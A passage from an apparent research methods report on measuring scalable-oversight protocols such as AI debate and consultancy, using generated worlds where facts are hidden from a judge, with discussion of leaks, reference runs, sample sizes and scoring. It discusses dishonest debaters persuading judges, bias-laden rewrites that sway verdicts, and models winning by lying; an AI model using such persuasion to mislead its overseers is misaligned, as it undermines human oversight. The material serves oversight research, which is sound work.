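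For an oversight curve, it is probably best to hide a random share of the facts from the judge and let it make a few queries that a program answers. The experimenter can then vary how much the judge doesn't know independently of how much it can verify.

### Leaks and their remedies

The 75% estimate assumes that a judge who lacks a necessary fact can only guess. A leak is any clue that lets such a judge do better than guessing, and it makes the knowledge gap smaller than the generator was set to produce.

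Names often give away facts that are meant to be hidden from the judge. Gong and colleagues base surnames on the family tree, so a judge who lacks the sentence naming someone's father could look for an older man with the same surname. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem. It takes real facts from the public database Wikidata and renames the people, places and institutions. It keeps related names consistent, so if Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. This makes the text coherent but makes it impossible to hide which city the university is in. In an oversight experiment, the program should draw names independently of every fact it may later hide.

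An invented name may also belong to something real. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) looks up invented cities and countries in GeoNames, a database of real places, and then searches the web for them. It checks drug and disease names against biomedical sources, compares the invented names with English word lists, and removes any that match something real. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) instead counts how often sampled names occur in the Pile, the training data of the models it studies. The median count per category ranged from 0 to 2 for invented names and from 112 to 1,989 for real ones. This check requires access to the training data, which the developers of most leading models don't publish.

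A behavioural test that needs no such access is to ask the judge the questions without giving it any text. Gu and colleagues found that models tested this way scored about 20 out of 100 on questions about the version of their world with real names, and close to zero on the same questions with invented names. But in oversight experiments, this test can miss knowledge that the judge recalls only after seeing part of the world. A judge who receives four fifths of a renamed world might recognise the original from those facts (a computer scientist at a certain university, with certain prizes and students) and recall the rest. Inventing the facts as well as the names avoids this.

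Even when every name is new, a judge may be able to guess a missing fact from common sense. Most people would expect mentors to train members of their own guild, so if the generator follows that rule, a judge can infer Peska's guild from her pupils. If the generator ignores the rule, the expectation misleads the judge, and accuracy on questions with a missing fact may fall below 50%. The best remedy is to assign guilds independently of mentorship and tell the judge this in its instructions. A judge who believes the instructions will then ignore the argument about Peska's pupils.

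Gu and colleagues leave such general knowledge in place because they want to test reasoning about realistic worlds. In one of their tasks, a model has to reach a target page by following links. In the renamed world, models had modest success on the easiest routes using only the links, because the links' structure and wording gave them some guidance.

Regular patterns in the writing can also give away an answer. If a program prints facts in the order the solver used them, the relevant ones stand next to each other. Order can affect a model's choices even when it looks harmless. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave models conflicting reports in constructed worlds and changed the order of the paragraphs but not when the events happened. This shifted the choices of Qwen3.5-27B by about 44 percentage points and those of GPT-6 Sol by only 0.2. Shuffling the sentences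 separately for every question prevents a fixed order from favouring one answer.

Wrong answers need the same care. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* prints only one question in full. Its correct answer has four sentences and cites a year and a percentage, while its wrong answer has two sentences and no figures. A judge could pick the more detailed answer without knowing anything about the continent. One example doesn't establish a pattern across all 106 questions. But the larger judge model sided with the wrong answer in only 1.9% of debates when it could check nothing, and no judge saw the two answers without a debate, so we can't tell how much of that success came from the debate. Writing both answers from one template, with the same length and level of detail, would remove this clue.

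If the answers are balanced exactly, the judge can use the balance to guess facts it wasn't given. In the 40-person world, suppose the judge knows that each guild has 20 members and can see the guilds of 32 people. By counting, it can tell which guild is more common among the remaining eight. Guessing that guild for each of them would be right about 62% of the time instead of 50%. This would raise the judge's accuracy on the example's questions by only one to two percentage points, because the guild is the only missing fact in about one question in eight. The experimenter can avoid the problem by choosing each person's guild with a separate coin flip and balancing the questions instead.

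The pattern of missing facts can also reveal which facts matter. If the program removed only the facts needed for the current question, a judge could infer from a blank next to Peska's name that her guild matters, even without following the chain of mentors. Also removing irrelevant facts hides which blanks matter.

### Worlds written by programs and by models

A language model can build the whole world, as with the fictional continents, or only turn facts that a program generates into prose. How much to delegate to the model depends on how the results compare in truth, variety and realism.

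Programs are more accurate than models because a fixed sentence repeats exactly what the database contains, whereas a model may change or add a fact. Gong and colleagues kept to templates for this reason. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compared model-written accounts of 366 days in one person's life with the documented record. On 19 days (5.2%), the account contradicted the record. Only 12 days contained a scene that the auditors could confirm. Most of the others placed real people, employers and settings in invented scenes, or contained scenes for which the auditors found no support. These rates may not carry over to generated worlds, since writing a life story leaves more room for invention than listing three facts about Peska. But additions are a danger there too. If a model writes that Peska came home with salt on her sleeves, the detail misleads the judge even though it contradicts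 nothing in the database.

One safeguard is to give the model strict instructions. *SearchGym* (2026) has a model write an encyclopedia of a fictional world, with instructions to treat the supplied facts as absolute truth and add no others. *ContinuousBench* (2026) has a model write about invented creatures in four formats, including encyclopedia entries and field notes, and also return a list of the attributes each article mentions. An oversight experiment could use such lists to find every article that contains a fact to be hidden from the judge, but the same model writes the list and the article, so a fact that it mentions but fails to list would stay in the judge's copy. A separate check is safer. For the 40-person world, a program could search the finished text for every passage that mentions both a person and a guild, and compare each one with the database.

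Language models vary their wording more than programs do. Gu and colleagues criticise fixed sentences like PhantomWiki's as too simple to test reasoning in realistic settings. A program can choose among many templates, and the generated encyclopedia in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* pads its template-based documents with extra text, but neither method produces the indirect hints and half-relevant detail of a real report. Programs usually vary the facts more, because a new seed gives a new combination with almost no extra work. The fictional-continent experiment had three worlds, compared with 475 in *CivWorldBench*.

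Realism depends on the pattern of facts as well as on the prose. PhantomWiki chooses friends at random, so its network has no hubs. In the worlds of Gu and colleagues, which copy their structure from Wikidata, most pages have few links and a small number have very many. Hiding a fact about one of these well-connected entities could affect hundreds of questions. Gu and colleagues use a program to sample connected facts and a model to write the documents under invented names, then replace those names with the real ones in further steps. The two resulting worlds have the same facts and sentence structures and differ only in the names.

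Realistic behaviour may also need some engineering. In the standard version of Freeciv, several of the personality traits that Li and colleagues wanted models to infer had little or no effect on how civilisations behaved, so the researchers had to change the game's code to make the traits matter. A hidden trait with so little effect would create a knowledge gap only for questions about the trait itself.

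Matched worlds can show whether realism affects the judge. Zhang and colleagues constructed 500 worlds, of which 300 form a tightly controlled core, 120 vary the structure of the evidence, and 80 express the same variables in more natural language. In a repeat run with Qwen3.5-27B, changing the order of the text shifted choices by 44 points in the core and 42 points across all 500 worlds, which implies about 38 points in the 200 worlds outside the core. The effect persisted when structure and wording changed, although the combined figure doesn't separate the two. The researchers caution that they controlled the natural-sounding versions too, so these are not real cases.

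Experimenters could make a cleaner comparison by writing each world twice, once from templates and once with a model, and removing the same facts from both versions. Each judge would answer the same questions about one of the two versions. If judges were similarly accurate on both versions at several gap sizes, the experimenters could use templates for the rest of the study and avoid having to check model-written text.

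## Checking that the parameter changes the knowledge gap and nothing else

Suppose an experimenter hides a fifth of the facts in a generated world and runs debates at two depths. The judges are right 85% of the time when a question needs four facts and 65% of the time when it needs sixteen. Missing facts and the judges' own mistakes both contribute to the fall, as in the simple model earlier. But the debaters can make mistakes too, since one of them has to explain a chain of sixteen facts. The experimenter can't tell from the debate scores how much of the 20-point fall comes from each cause.

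### Three reference runs

Three more measurements at each setting can separate the causes, all on the same questions as the debates:

- the judge answering without help, from its partial copy of the world;
- the judge answering without help, but with every fact;
- the informed model answering by itself.

As before, the difference between the judge's two scores measures how much the missing facts lower its performance. The informed model's score shows whether it can give the answer that the protocol is supposed to help the judge find.

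The two judge runs should differ only in the facts the judge is given. Kumar and colleagues used the same judge model and scoring with and without the source, and changed only the block of the prompt that held it. But the score without the source depended on what else the judge was shown. On one set of factual questions, the judge wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when shown only the answer, and 54% when also shown the question. The researchers suspect that the question led the judge to compare the answer with its own guess, although the two prompts also differed in wording. Before the first run, an experimenter should therefore decide what to show the unaided judge, and keep it the same at every setting. Human judges cannot forget the facts between runs, so each run also needs different people.

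These scores give a simple measure of how well a protocol works:

gap recovered = (protocol − alone) / (informed − alone)

Here "protocol" is the judge's accuracy under debate or consultancy, "alone" is its accuracy with the partial copy and no help, and "informed" is its accuracy with every fact. If a judge scores 60% alone, 95% with every fact and 80% after a debate, the debate recovered 20 of the 35 percentage points lost to the missing facts, so the gap recovered is 20/35, or 0.57.

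The result can be negative if the debaters mislead the judge more than they help, or above 1 if they help with the reasoning as well as the facts. For example, a judge might score 51% alone, 81% with every fact on a long chain, and 90% after a debater sets out the steps in order, which gives 1.3. Running the same debate with a judge who has every fact shows how much of the improvement comes from help with reasoning.

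Gap recovered also becomes unstable when the denominator is small. If the judge scores 92% alone and 95% with every fact, a debate score of 94% gives 0.67 and a score of 93% gives 0.33, so a one-point drop in the debate score halves the result.

This can happen at both ends of an oversight curve. The table below uses the simple model from earlier, with a judge who holds each fact with probability 0.8 and gets each step right 97% of the time. It assumes the true gap recovered is 0.5 and each measured accuracy has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of two percentage points.

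| Facts needed | Judge alone | Judge with every fact | Standard error of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.8% | 98.5% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 68.1% | 94.3% | 0.09 |
| 8 | 56.6% | 89.2% | 0.08 |
| 16 | 50.9% | 80.7% | 0.08 |
| 32 | 50.0% | 68.9% | 0.13 |
| 64 | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0.34 |

When only one fact is needed, the judge usually has it already, so there is little to recover. When sixty-four are needed, the judge makes so many mistakes that having every fact hardly helps, and the two reference scores are only seven points apart even though the knowledge gap in bits is at its maximum. Experimenters should always report the underlying accuracies, and preferably omit gap recovered where the reference scores are less than about 15 points apart.

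### When the informed model fails too

As worlds get larger and chains get longer, the informed model starts to make mistakes too. In a debate, the model assigned the right answer may then defend it with a wrong step, which its opponent can truthfully attack. In open consultancy, the model may work out a wrong answer and argue for it. The judge's accuracy falls in both cases, even if the judge is missing the same number of facts as before. This drop shouldn't be read as a wider knowledge gap, because the informed model doesn't know the answer either.

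*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) shows how large this effect can be when there is no knowledge gap. It tested teams of three language models on logic puzzles with four to nine characters. Each character is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The solver has to work out every role from the characters' statements. All three models could see the whole puzzle. They proposed solutions, discussed the characters one at a time, revised their answers and voted.

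Discussion helped at every puzzle size. With four characters, the share of puzzles the teams solved rose from 17% to 69%. With six it rose from 6% to 47%, and with eight from 3% to 36%. A separate supervisor model broke ties in the final vote, which may explain some of the gain. Accuracy after discussion was 33 percentage points lower with eight characters than with four, even though every model had all the facts.

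Part of that fall comes from the scoring, because a team had to get every role right and larger puzzles have more roles. If teams got each role right independently of the others, the scores would imply about 91% accuracy per role with four characters and 88% with eight. But in a regression by Wu and colleagues, larger puzzles also lowered the share of roles each team got right. The strongest predictor of that share was the team's accuracy before the discussion. An oversight experiment can avoid the scoring problem by asking for one role, whatever the size of the puzzle.

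Single models also fail more often as problems grow. Malek and colleagues generated tasks that become more laborious as a parameter rises but require no new ideas. In one, a model was given a logical formula and four ways of setting its variables to true or false, and had to pick the one that made the formula true. OpenAI's o1 was right at least 98% of the time with formulas up to four levels deep, 73% to 80% at a depth of eight, and 35% to 43% at a depth of twelve. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

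Changes that seem harmless can also lower a model's score. In a set of arithmetic word problems with one irrelevant character, adding 60 irrelevant sentences lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 75% to 50%, but o1's only from 50% to 45%. When o1 had to find the negation of a formula twelve levels deep, replacing single-letter names with random 20-character strings lowered its accuracy from 75% to 62%. Enlarging a world adds irrelevant sentences and often longer names, so it can weaken the informed model without hiding anything from the judge.

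These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Several models from 2026 can handle longer chains, but they also fail once the chains are long enough. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) asked eight models whether statements followed from sets of facts and rules, with 200 questions at each of twelve depths. Half the statements were provable, so guessing would score 50%. Every model was nearly perfect on the shallowest questions. GPT-5.5 stayed highly accurate up to a depth of 16 but fell to 67% at a depth of 20, and most of the others were close to guessing beyond a depth of ten.

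Many of the models failed by answering "unprovable" more and more often. At a depth of 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements. A test set made up mostly of unprovable statements would have hidden this failure.

A model may also reach a correct answer for a false reason. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable statements at a depth of 22, but according to an automated analysis, its reasoning summaries identified the missing fact in only 34 of those cases. In a debate, such a model would give the judge a false argument for a true conclusion. Experimenters should therefore check the informed model's answer and also compare its derivation with the solver's.

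The depth at which accuracy collapses varies widely between models. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 3.1 was almost perfect on the longest proof problems, while GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below 40%. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that average pass rates fell steadily as puzzles became more complex, though GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% overall. An experimenter who switches to a new informed model therefore has to repeat the reference run with that model at every setting.

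A judge may be unable to tell that the informed model has failed. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) studies a guessing game in which a questioner tries to identify one of N articles by questioning a better-informed answerer. The questioner cannot detect a wrong answer, so every later question is wasted. With 16 articles, five leading models gave no wrong answers in a combined 40 games, but Claude Opus 5 gave a wrong answer in five of its eight games. Losses became more common as N grew. When a judge is misled in this way, its score alone won't show whether the judge or the informed model was at fault.

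### Separating depth from length, and removing the informed model's mistakes

In Al-Negheimish and colleagues' main test, the proof needed every fact in the text, so longer chains came with longer texts. The median text grew from 133 tokens at depth 0 to about 62,000 at depth 22. The correlation between depth and text length was 0.97, which left no reliable way to separate their effects.

The researchers therefore ran a second test, in which questions of different depths shared the same text of about 2,600 tokens. In the original test, average accuracy across four models with public weights fell from 99% at depth 0 to 70% at depth 10. With shared texts, it fell from 85.5% to 68%. So greater depth lowered accuracy by about 17 points when length stayed the same. The longer text also lowered accuracy by about 14 points at depth 0, where a question only requires looking up a single fact. A world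 generator can use the same design by producing questions of several depths about each world.

The generator can also prevent the informed model's mistakes, because it has already saved the derivation of every answer. If both debaters receive this derivation along with the facts, neither needs to work out the answer, and increasing the depth mainly tests the judge and the debate. But real models in need of oversight won't come with a derivation that a program has checked. To keep that realism, an experimenter can instead stop at the greatest depth where the informed model alone is right at least, say, 95% of the time.

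A third possibility is to drop the questions that the informed model gets wrong. This leaves easier questions, especially at great depth, where the model fails more often. The experimenter would have to recalculate the judge's scores on the remaining questions, both for the judge working alone and for the judge given every fact. Otherwise the easier questions would make the protocol look more effective than it is.

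### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

A public argument in 2025 showed how hard it can be to tell a reasoning failure from a flaw in the test. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested language models on four kinds of puzzle of adjustable size. Most of the argument was about two of them, Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, which takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

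Models that reason at length before answering, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Near that size they began to write less reasoning, although they hadn't reached their length limit. Giving them the solution method for Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

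*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) attributed the models' failures to the tests. In Tower of Hanoi, the models had to print every move, and at about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for no more than 12 or 13 disks. River Crossing had a more serious fault, because the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The Apple team had therefore marked models wrong for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would solve Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. Claude Opus wrote most of the paper, and Malek and colleagues say it began as a joke, but they accept that some of its criticisms are legitimate.

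In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and kept their conclusion. Models had already begun to fail at seven or eight disks, which need only 127 or 255 moves. In River Crossing, most failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Lawsen acknowledges that the failures come well before the output limit and suggests that models cut long answers short. But stopping early doesn't explain wrong moves, and with eight disks the first one typically came after about 40 moves.

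*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the output-limit explanation with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model was asked for only a few moves of Tower of Hanoi at a time, with each request starting from the position already reached, and it still failed at around eight disks. The River Crossing tests used only solvable puzzles. Gemini solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four people, but struggled with four or five pairs when it held three. The paper attributes this difficulty to how few solutions the smaller puzzles have.

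Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, and output limits could have affected the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles. The failures at eight disks are harder to dismiss, at least for the models of that time. Asking for a program measured something different, because a model can know a method and still make mistakes when it carries out hundreds of steps without running code. An informed model that can run code might therefore stay reliable at much greater depths than one that can't, so experimenters should report which kind they used.

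Experimenters using a world generator should first have the solver confirm that every question has an answer, before any model sees it. Short answers spare a model from printing thousands of moves, but it can still run out of tokens while reasoning. In the Prolog test, Qwen3.5 models sometimes used up their allowance before giving a yes/no answer, even at a depth of ten, where the text was only about 2,500 tokens long. Experimenters should count such unfinished answers separately from wrong ones. They also need to measure difficulty at each setting, because River Crossing shows that a larger puzzle isn't necessarily harder.

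### Why the amount withheld is a poor measure

Hiding more material doesn't necessarily widen the knowledge gap, even when the informed model is reliable and every question is sound. The clearest measurements come from the October 2026 preprint by Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho. In the test mentioned earlier, a judge found almost as many errors with 11% of the source as with all of it. That 11% consisted of the three sentences closest to each claim. With only these sentences, the judge also raised more false alarms (3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36), so the result missed the target the researchers had set in advance.

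The researchers then gave the judge everything except those sentences, which made up 11% of the source. False alarms nearly tripled, whereas withholding the other 89% had done little harm.

Replacing a text with the wrong one can be worse than removing it. Kumar and colleagues gave material from a different question to the small question-answering model mentioned earlier, and its accuracy fell from 32% with no material to 20%. A second model's accuracy fell from 45% to 20%. A judge given the wrong source flagged more text, so it found more of the errors than a judge with no source (76% instead of 61%) but also raised more false alarms (20.9 per error-free answer instead of 12.4).

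Even accurate and relevant material can make a judge less accurate. When the judge checked news summaries against the original article, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faulty and correct sentences) was 0.769. Adding a good human-written summary reduced this to 0.618, apparently because the judge marked correct sentences as faulty when the human summary left out their content. A reference answer did help on questions with a single right answer.

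These results suggest that replacing hidden facts with filler, to keep the judge's copy the same length, could confuse the judge as well as leave it uninformed. A clearly marked blank is safer. If the length has to stay constant, the judge should get the same filler in the run where it sees every fact, so that the filler affects both scores.

In a generated world, the experimenter can easily test whether the hidden facts are the ones that matter. Hiding only irrelevant facts should leave the judge's accuracy unchanged. If the judge is missing many facts, restoring only the necessary ones should bring its accuracy back to the level it reaches with every fact. If accuracy stays below that level, the blanks themselves are probably distracting the judge.

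The preprint's theory held up less well than its measurements. Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions before the relevant runs and tested 81. Of those, 32 met their targets and 50 went in the predicted direction, and most of the theory's quantitative predictions failed. The researchers report this openly, but they kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm when they were made. The 11% figure comes from 166 answers in one dataset and could be very different for another kind of text.

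### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The judge alone beats guessing on questions where it lacks a necessary fact | A leak or prior knowledge | Draw names and facts independently, balance the answers, shuffle the text |
| The judge alone does worse than guessing | Misleading expectations or filler | Explain how the program assigned the facts, and leave marked blanks |
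| Hiding more facts doesn't change accuracy | The facts are irrelevant or appear elsewhere, or the judge is already guessing | Count the relevant facts missing from each question |
| The judge gets worse even with every fact | Longer chains or longer texts | Ask questions of several depths about the same world |
| The informed model gets worse by itself | The question is beyond its ability | Supply the solver's derivation, or stop at a lower setting |
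| The informed model is right but its derivation is wrong | It is guessing, or it defaults to one answer | Check derivations, and report accuracy separately for "yes" and "no" |
| Every model drops to almost zero at the same size | Unsolvable questions or output limits | Run the solver on every question, ask for short answers, and count unfinished ones separately |
| Gap recovered jumps between neighbouring settings | The judge's two reference scores are close together | Report the accuracies themselves, or collect more judgments |
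| Gap recovered is above 1 | The protocol also helps the judge to reason | Run the protocol with a judge who has every fact |

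## Measuring judge accuracy at each gap size

Hiding 20 facts about a generated world from the judge may make one question unanswerable without affecting another. If an experimenter draws new worlds, questions and hidden facts at every gap size, part of the difference in accuracy between gap sizes will come from those draws. Asking the same questions about the same worlds at every gap size removes much of this noise.

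### Hiding facts in a fixed random order

The program can shuffle the facts of a world once and always hide them in that order. In the 40-person world, which has 120 facts, it leaves the first 5, 10, 20 or 40 facts on the list out of the judge's copy, so each setting hides everything the smaller ones did. Suppose Peska's guild is 17th on the list, and the other two facts needed for the question about Ilvan come after the 40th. The judge can work out the answer when 5 or 10 facts are missing and has to guess when 20 or 40 are. If the program drew a new set of facts to hide at each setting, the judge might lack Peska's guild when 10 facts are missing but have it when 20 are.

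Across many such worlds, an unaided judge who makes no reasoning mistakes would be right 94% of the time with 5 facts hidden, 88% with 10, 79% with 20 and 65% with 40. Each world needs its own order for hiding facts, so that no type of fact is always hidden first. The program should also save how many of the facts needed to answer each question are hidden, to plot on the horizontal axis.

Debates also add noise because some answers are easier to defend than others. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) has both debaters argue each side and averages the results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* swaps the order of the arguments, which turns 100 items into 200 debates. Choosing the honest side and the first speaker at random, with equal numbers of each arrangement at every setting, requires fewer debates.

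A judge can also use timing to tell which side is honest. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so they waited until both speeches were ready before showing either to the judge.

Speeches should keep the same style at every gap size. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's later speeches to add jargon, fallacies, extra length or an early framing of the case. Verdicts moved towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it accused the real culprit. The researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six language models, so a typical rewrite may have a smaller effect. Even so, if debaters write longer speeches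 at larger gaps, the length alone could change the judge's accuracy.

### How many judgments, and from how many worlds

Suppose the judge's true accuracy is 75% at one setting and 70% at the next. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning that an experiment would detect this difference four times out of five, with a 5% risk of a false positive when there is no difference. The number of independent judgments needed at each setting is then

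(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.75 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250.

A ten-point drop, from 75% to 65%, would need only about 330. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that does this calculation.

Asking the same questions at both settings reduces the number of questions needed. In the simple model from earlier, a judge with 75% accuracy can work out half the questions and guesses the rest, while a judge with 70% accuracy can work out 40%. With nested hiding, the judge gets that 40% right at both settings, so only the other 60% add noise to the comparison. About 930 questions are then enough, each judged once at each setting.

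*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a general formula for such paired comparisons that also covers repeated answers to the same question. In one example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers to each instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repeated answers are useful when questions are scarce, but a generator can easily produce more, so asking ten new questions is usually better than asking one question ten times.

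These numbers assume that the judgments are independent, but judgments about one world usually aren't. Joreth, Harrik and Tolm all have Peska as their mentor, and Peska's mentor is Wenlo. If the program hides Wenlo's guild, the judge has to guess on the questions about all three. The standard correction multiplies the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of questions per world and ρ is the correlation between two judgments about the same world. The table shows what telling 75% from 70% then requires at each setting.

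| Questions per world | Judgments (worlds) if ρ = 0.05 | Judgments (worlds) if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 (1,250) | 1,250 (1,250) |
| 5 | 1,500 (300) | 2,250 (450) |
| 20 | 2,430 (122) | 5,990 (300) |
| 100 | 7,430 (74) | 25,960 (260) |

At a correlation of 0.05, 60 worlds would not be enough, however many questions were asked about each. The table assumes different worlds at each setting. A nested design, which reuses the same worlds, usually needs fewer worlds because whatever makes a world easy or hard at both settings cancels out.

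The correlation in a new generator is unknown until somebody runs a pilot, and it can be large. Miller compared standard errors with and without the correction on existing tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the corrected error was three times as large as the uncorrected one, so the same precision would take about nine times as many questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the corrected error was only 10% larger.

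An oversight experiment should treat the world as the unit of analysis and resample whole worlds. Similarly, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses several paraphrases of each question and resamples whole questions, not single paraphrases.

The US standards agency NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population they represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) estimates these quantities with mixed models, which are regressions that separate several sources of variation. An oversight curve should describe any world the generator could produce, so its margin of error has to account for variation between worlds.

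### Two kinds of error, and confidence

A judge can err by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19 after a debate or a consultancy. Judges were right in 60% of the consultancies. They accepted the consultant's answer in 84% of sessions where it was right and 63% where it was wrong, so four out of five errors came from accepting a wrong answer. A much more suspicious judge, who accepted 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, would also score 60%.

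False alarms do harm too if a system acts on them. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its work using reports from a judge that hadn't seen the task. The share of task constraints the work met fell from 84% to 70%. When they told the model to revise without giving it a report, the share rose to 87%.

In a debate between two answers, a judge who accepts the wrong one also rejects the right one, so the two count as a single error. Experimenters can still record errors separately by whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no" and by whether the honest side speaks first. If the informed model chooses which answer to defend, they should also record how often the judge accepts a wrong choice. Kenton and colleagues recommend this for protocols used in training, where a judge who accepts the model's mistakes would reinforce them.

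Accuracy also treats a judge who is 51% sure the same as one who is 99% sure. Experimenters can ask for a probability and grade it with a proper scoring rule, under which judges do best on average by stating what they really believe. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. Before the penalty for length, a judge who says 50% scores −1. One who says 80% scores −0.32 if right and −2.32 if wrong. Another round is worth asking for only if the judge expects it to remove at least 0.05 bits of uncertainty.

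The logarithmic score also estimates the knowledge gap. If the unaided judge reasons perfectly and states accurate probabilities, the negative of its average score is the gap in bits. Mistakes and overconfidence make this estimate too large.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule that avoids infinite penalties. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Rahman and colleagues' judges averaged 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so they would have scored better after consultancies by always saying 50%.

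Stated confidence may also help an overseer decide which verdicts to rely on. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, people who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time. They were right 75.0% of the time when they stated a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, but they did so in only 27.6% of judgments.

### The agent score difference

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure of a protocol. They measure how much an informed model gains by arguing for the truth. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on each question, with the model arguing for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. Let p_true be the probability the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and p_false the probability the judge gives the false answer in the second. The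 agent score difference is

log(p_true) − log(p_false).

If the judge believes the model with probability 0.8 when it tells the truth and 0.6 when it lies, the difference between the natural logs of those probabilities is about 0.29. If the difference is zero, the model gains nothing by being honest, and if it is negative, the model does better by lying.

One argument uses an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust. The model picks an answer and the judge always believes it. If the model is right 95% of the time, so is the judge, even though nobody has checked the answers. The agent score difference is zero because the judge would believe a lie just as readily.

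They also argue that protocols give the judge different amounts of information. A judge who reads a debate learns facts that an unaided judge never sees, so higher accuracy may reflect the extra information rather than rules that favour honesty. Two debaters can also reveal twice as much as one consultant. Michael and colleagues adjusted for this by doubling the consultant's limits on length and quotations, but it isn't obvious how to adjust for every difference. The agent score difference avoids the problem by comparing two runs of the same protocol. Extra information can still change the agent score difference, since a judge who learns more facts can catch more lies, but only to the extent that it helps honesty.

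Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They used a version based on the Brier score, with a maximum of 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, the judge alone 1.24, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. Debate's lead over the judge alone was slight, and they describe the experiment as small and demonstrative.

The Brier version simplifies to 2 × (p_true − p_false). If a consultant argues for each side half the time, the judge gives the truth an average probability of ½ + (p_true − p_false)/2. Both quantities therefore produce the same ranking of protocols when the experimenter assigns the sides evenly, but the rankings can differ when the model chooses its own answer, as in OpenTrust.

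Accuracy is still worth reporting as well, because a developer needs to know how many wrong verdicts to expect and the agent score difference doesn't measure that. The logarithmic form of the difference is the same for probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 as for 0.4 and 0.3, though in the second case the judge believes neither argument. Most earlier experiments report accuracy, and gap recovered uses it. Experimenters can calculate both measures from the same runs if the consultant argues both sides of every question.

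### Fitting a curve to the measurements

Perception researchers have long fitted curves to the share of correct answers people give as a signal gets stronger. *Action Planning and the Timescale of Evidence Accumulation* uses one that rises from 50%, the guessing rate, to a ceiling somewhat below 100%. Turned round so that accuracy falls as the gap g grows, it becomes

accuracy = f + (c − f) × exp(−(g/a)^b).

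Here f is the floor and c is the ceiling. At a gap of a, the judge's accuracy is above the floor by about 37% of c − f, and b sets how sharply accuracy falls. If g is the number of facts needed, the unaided judge in the earlier table follows this formula exactly, with f = 50%, c = 100%, a = 3.9 and b = 1.

Setting the formula's ceiling at 100% makes the judge's own reasoning mistakes look like effects of the knowledge gap. In *Stereoscopic Vision in the Absence of the Lateral Occipital Cortex*, removing a 1% allowance for careless errors made some of the estimated thresholds artificially large. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* points out that errors at the easiest setting tested don't establish the ceiling, because that setting may still have been hard enough to cause some of them. An oversight experiment can measure the ceiling directly by testing the judge with nothing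 hidden.

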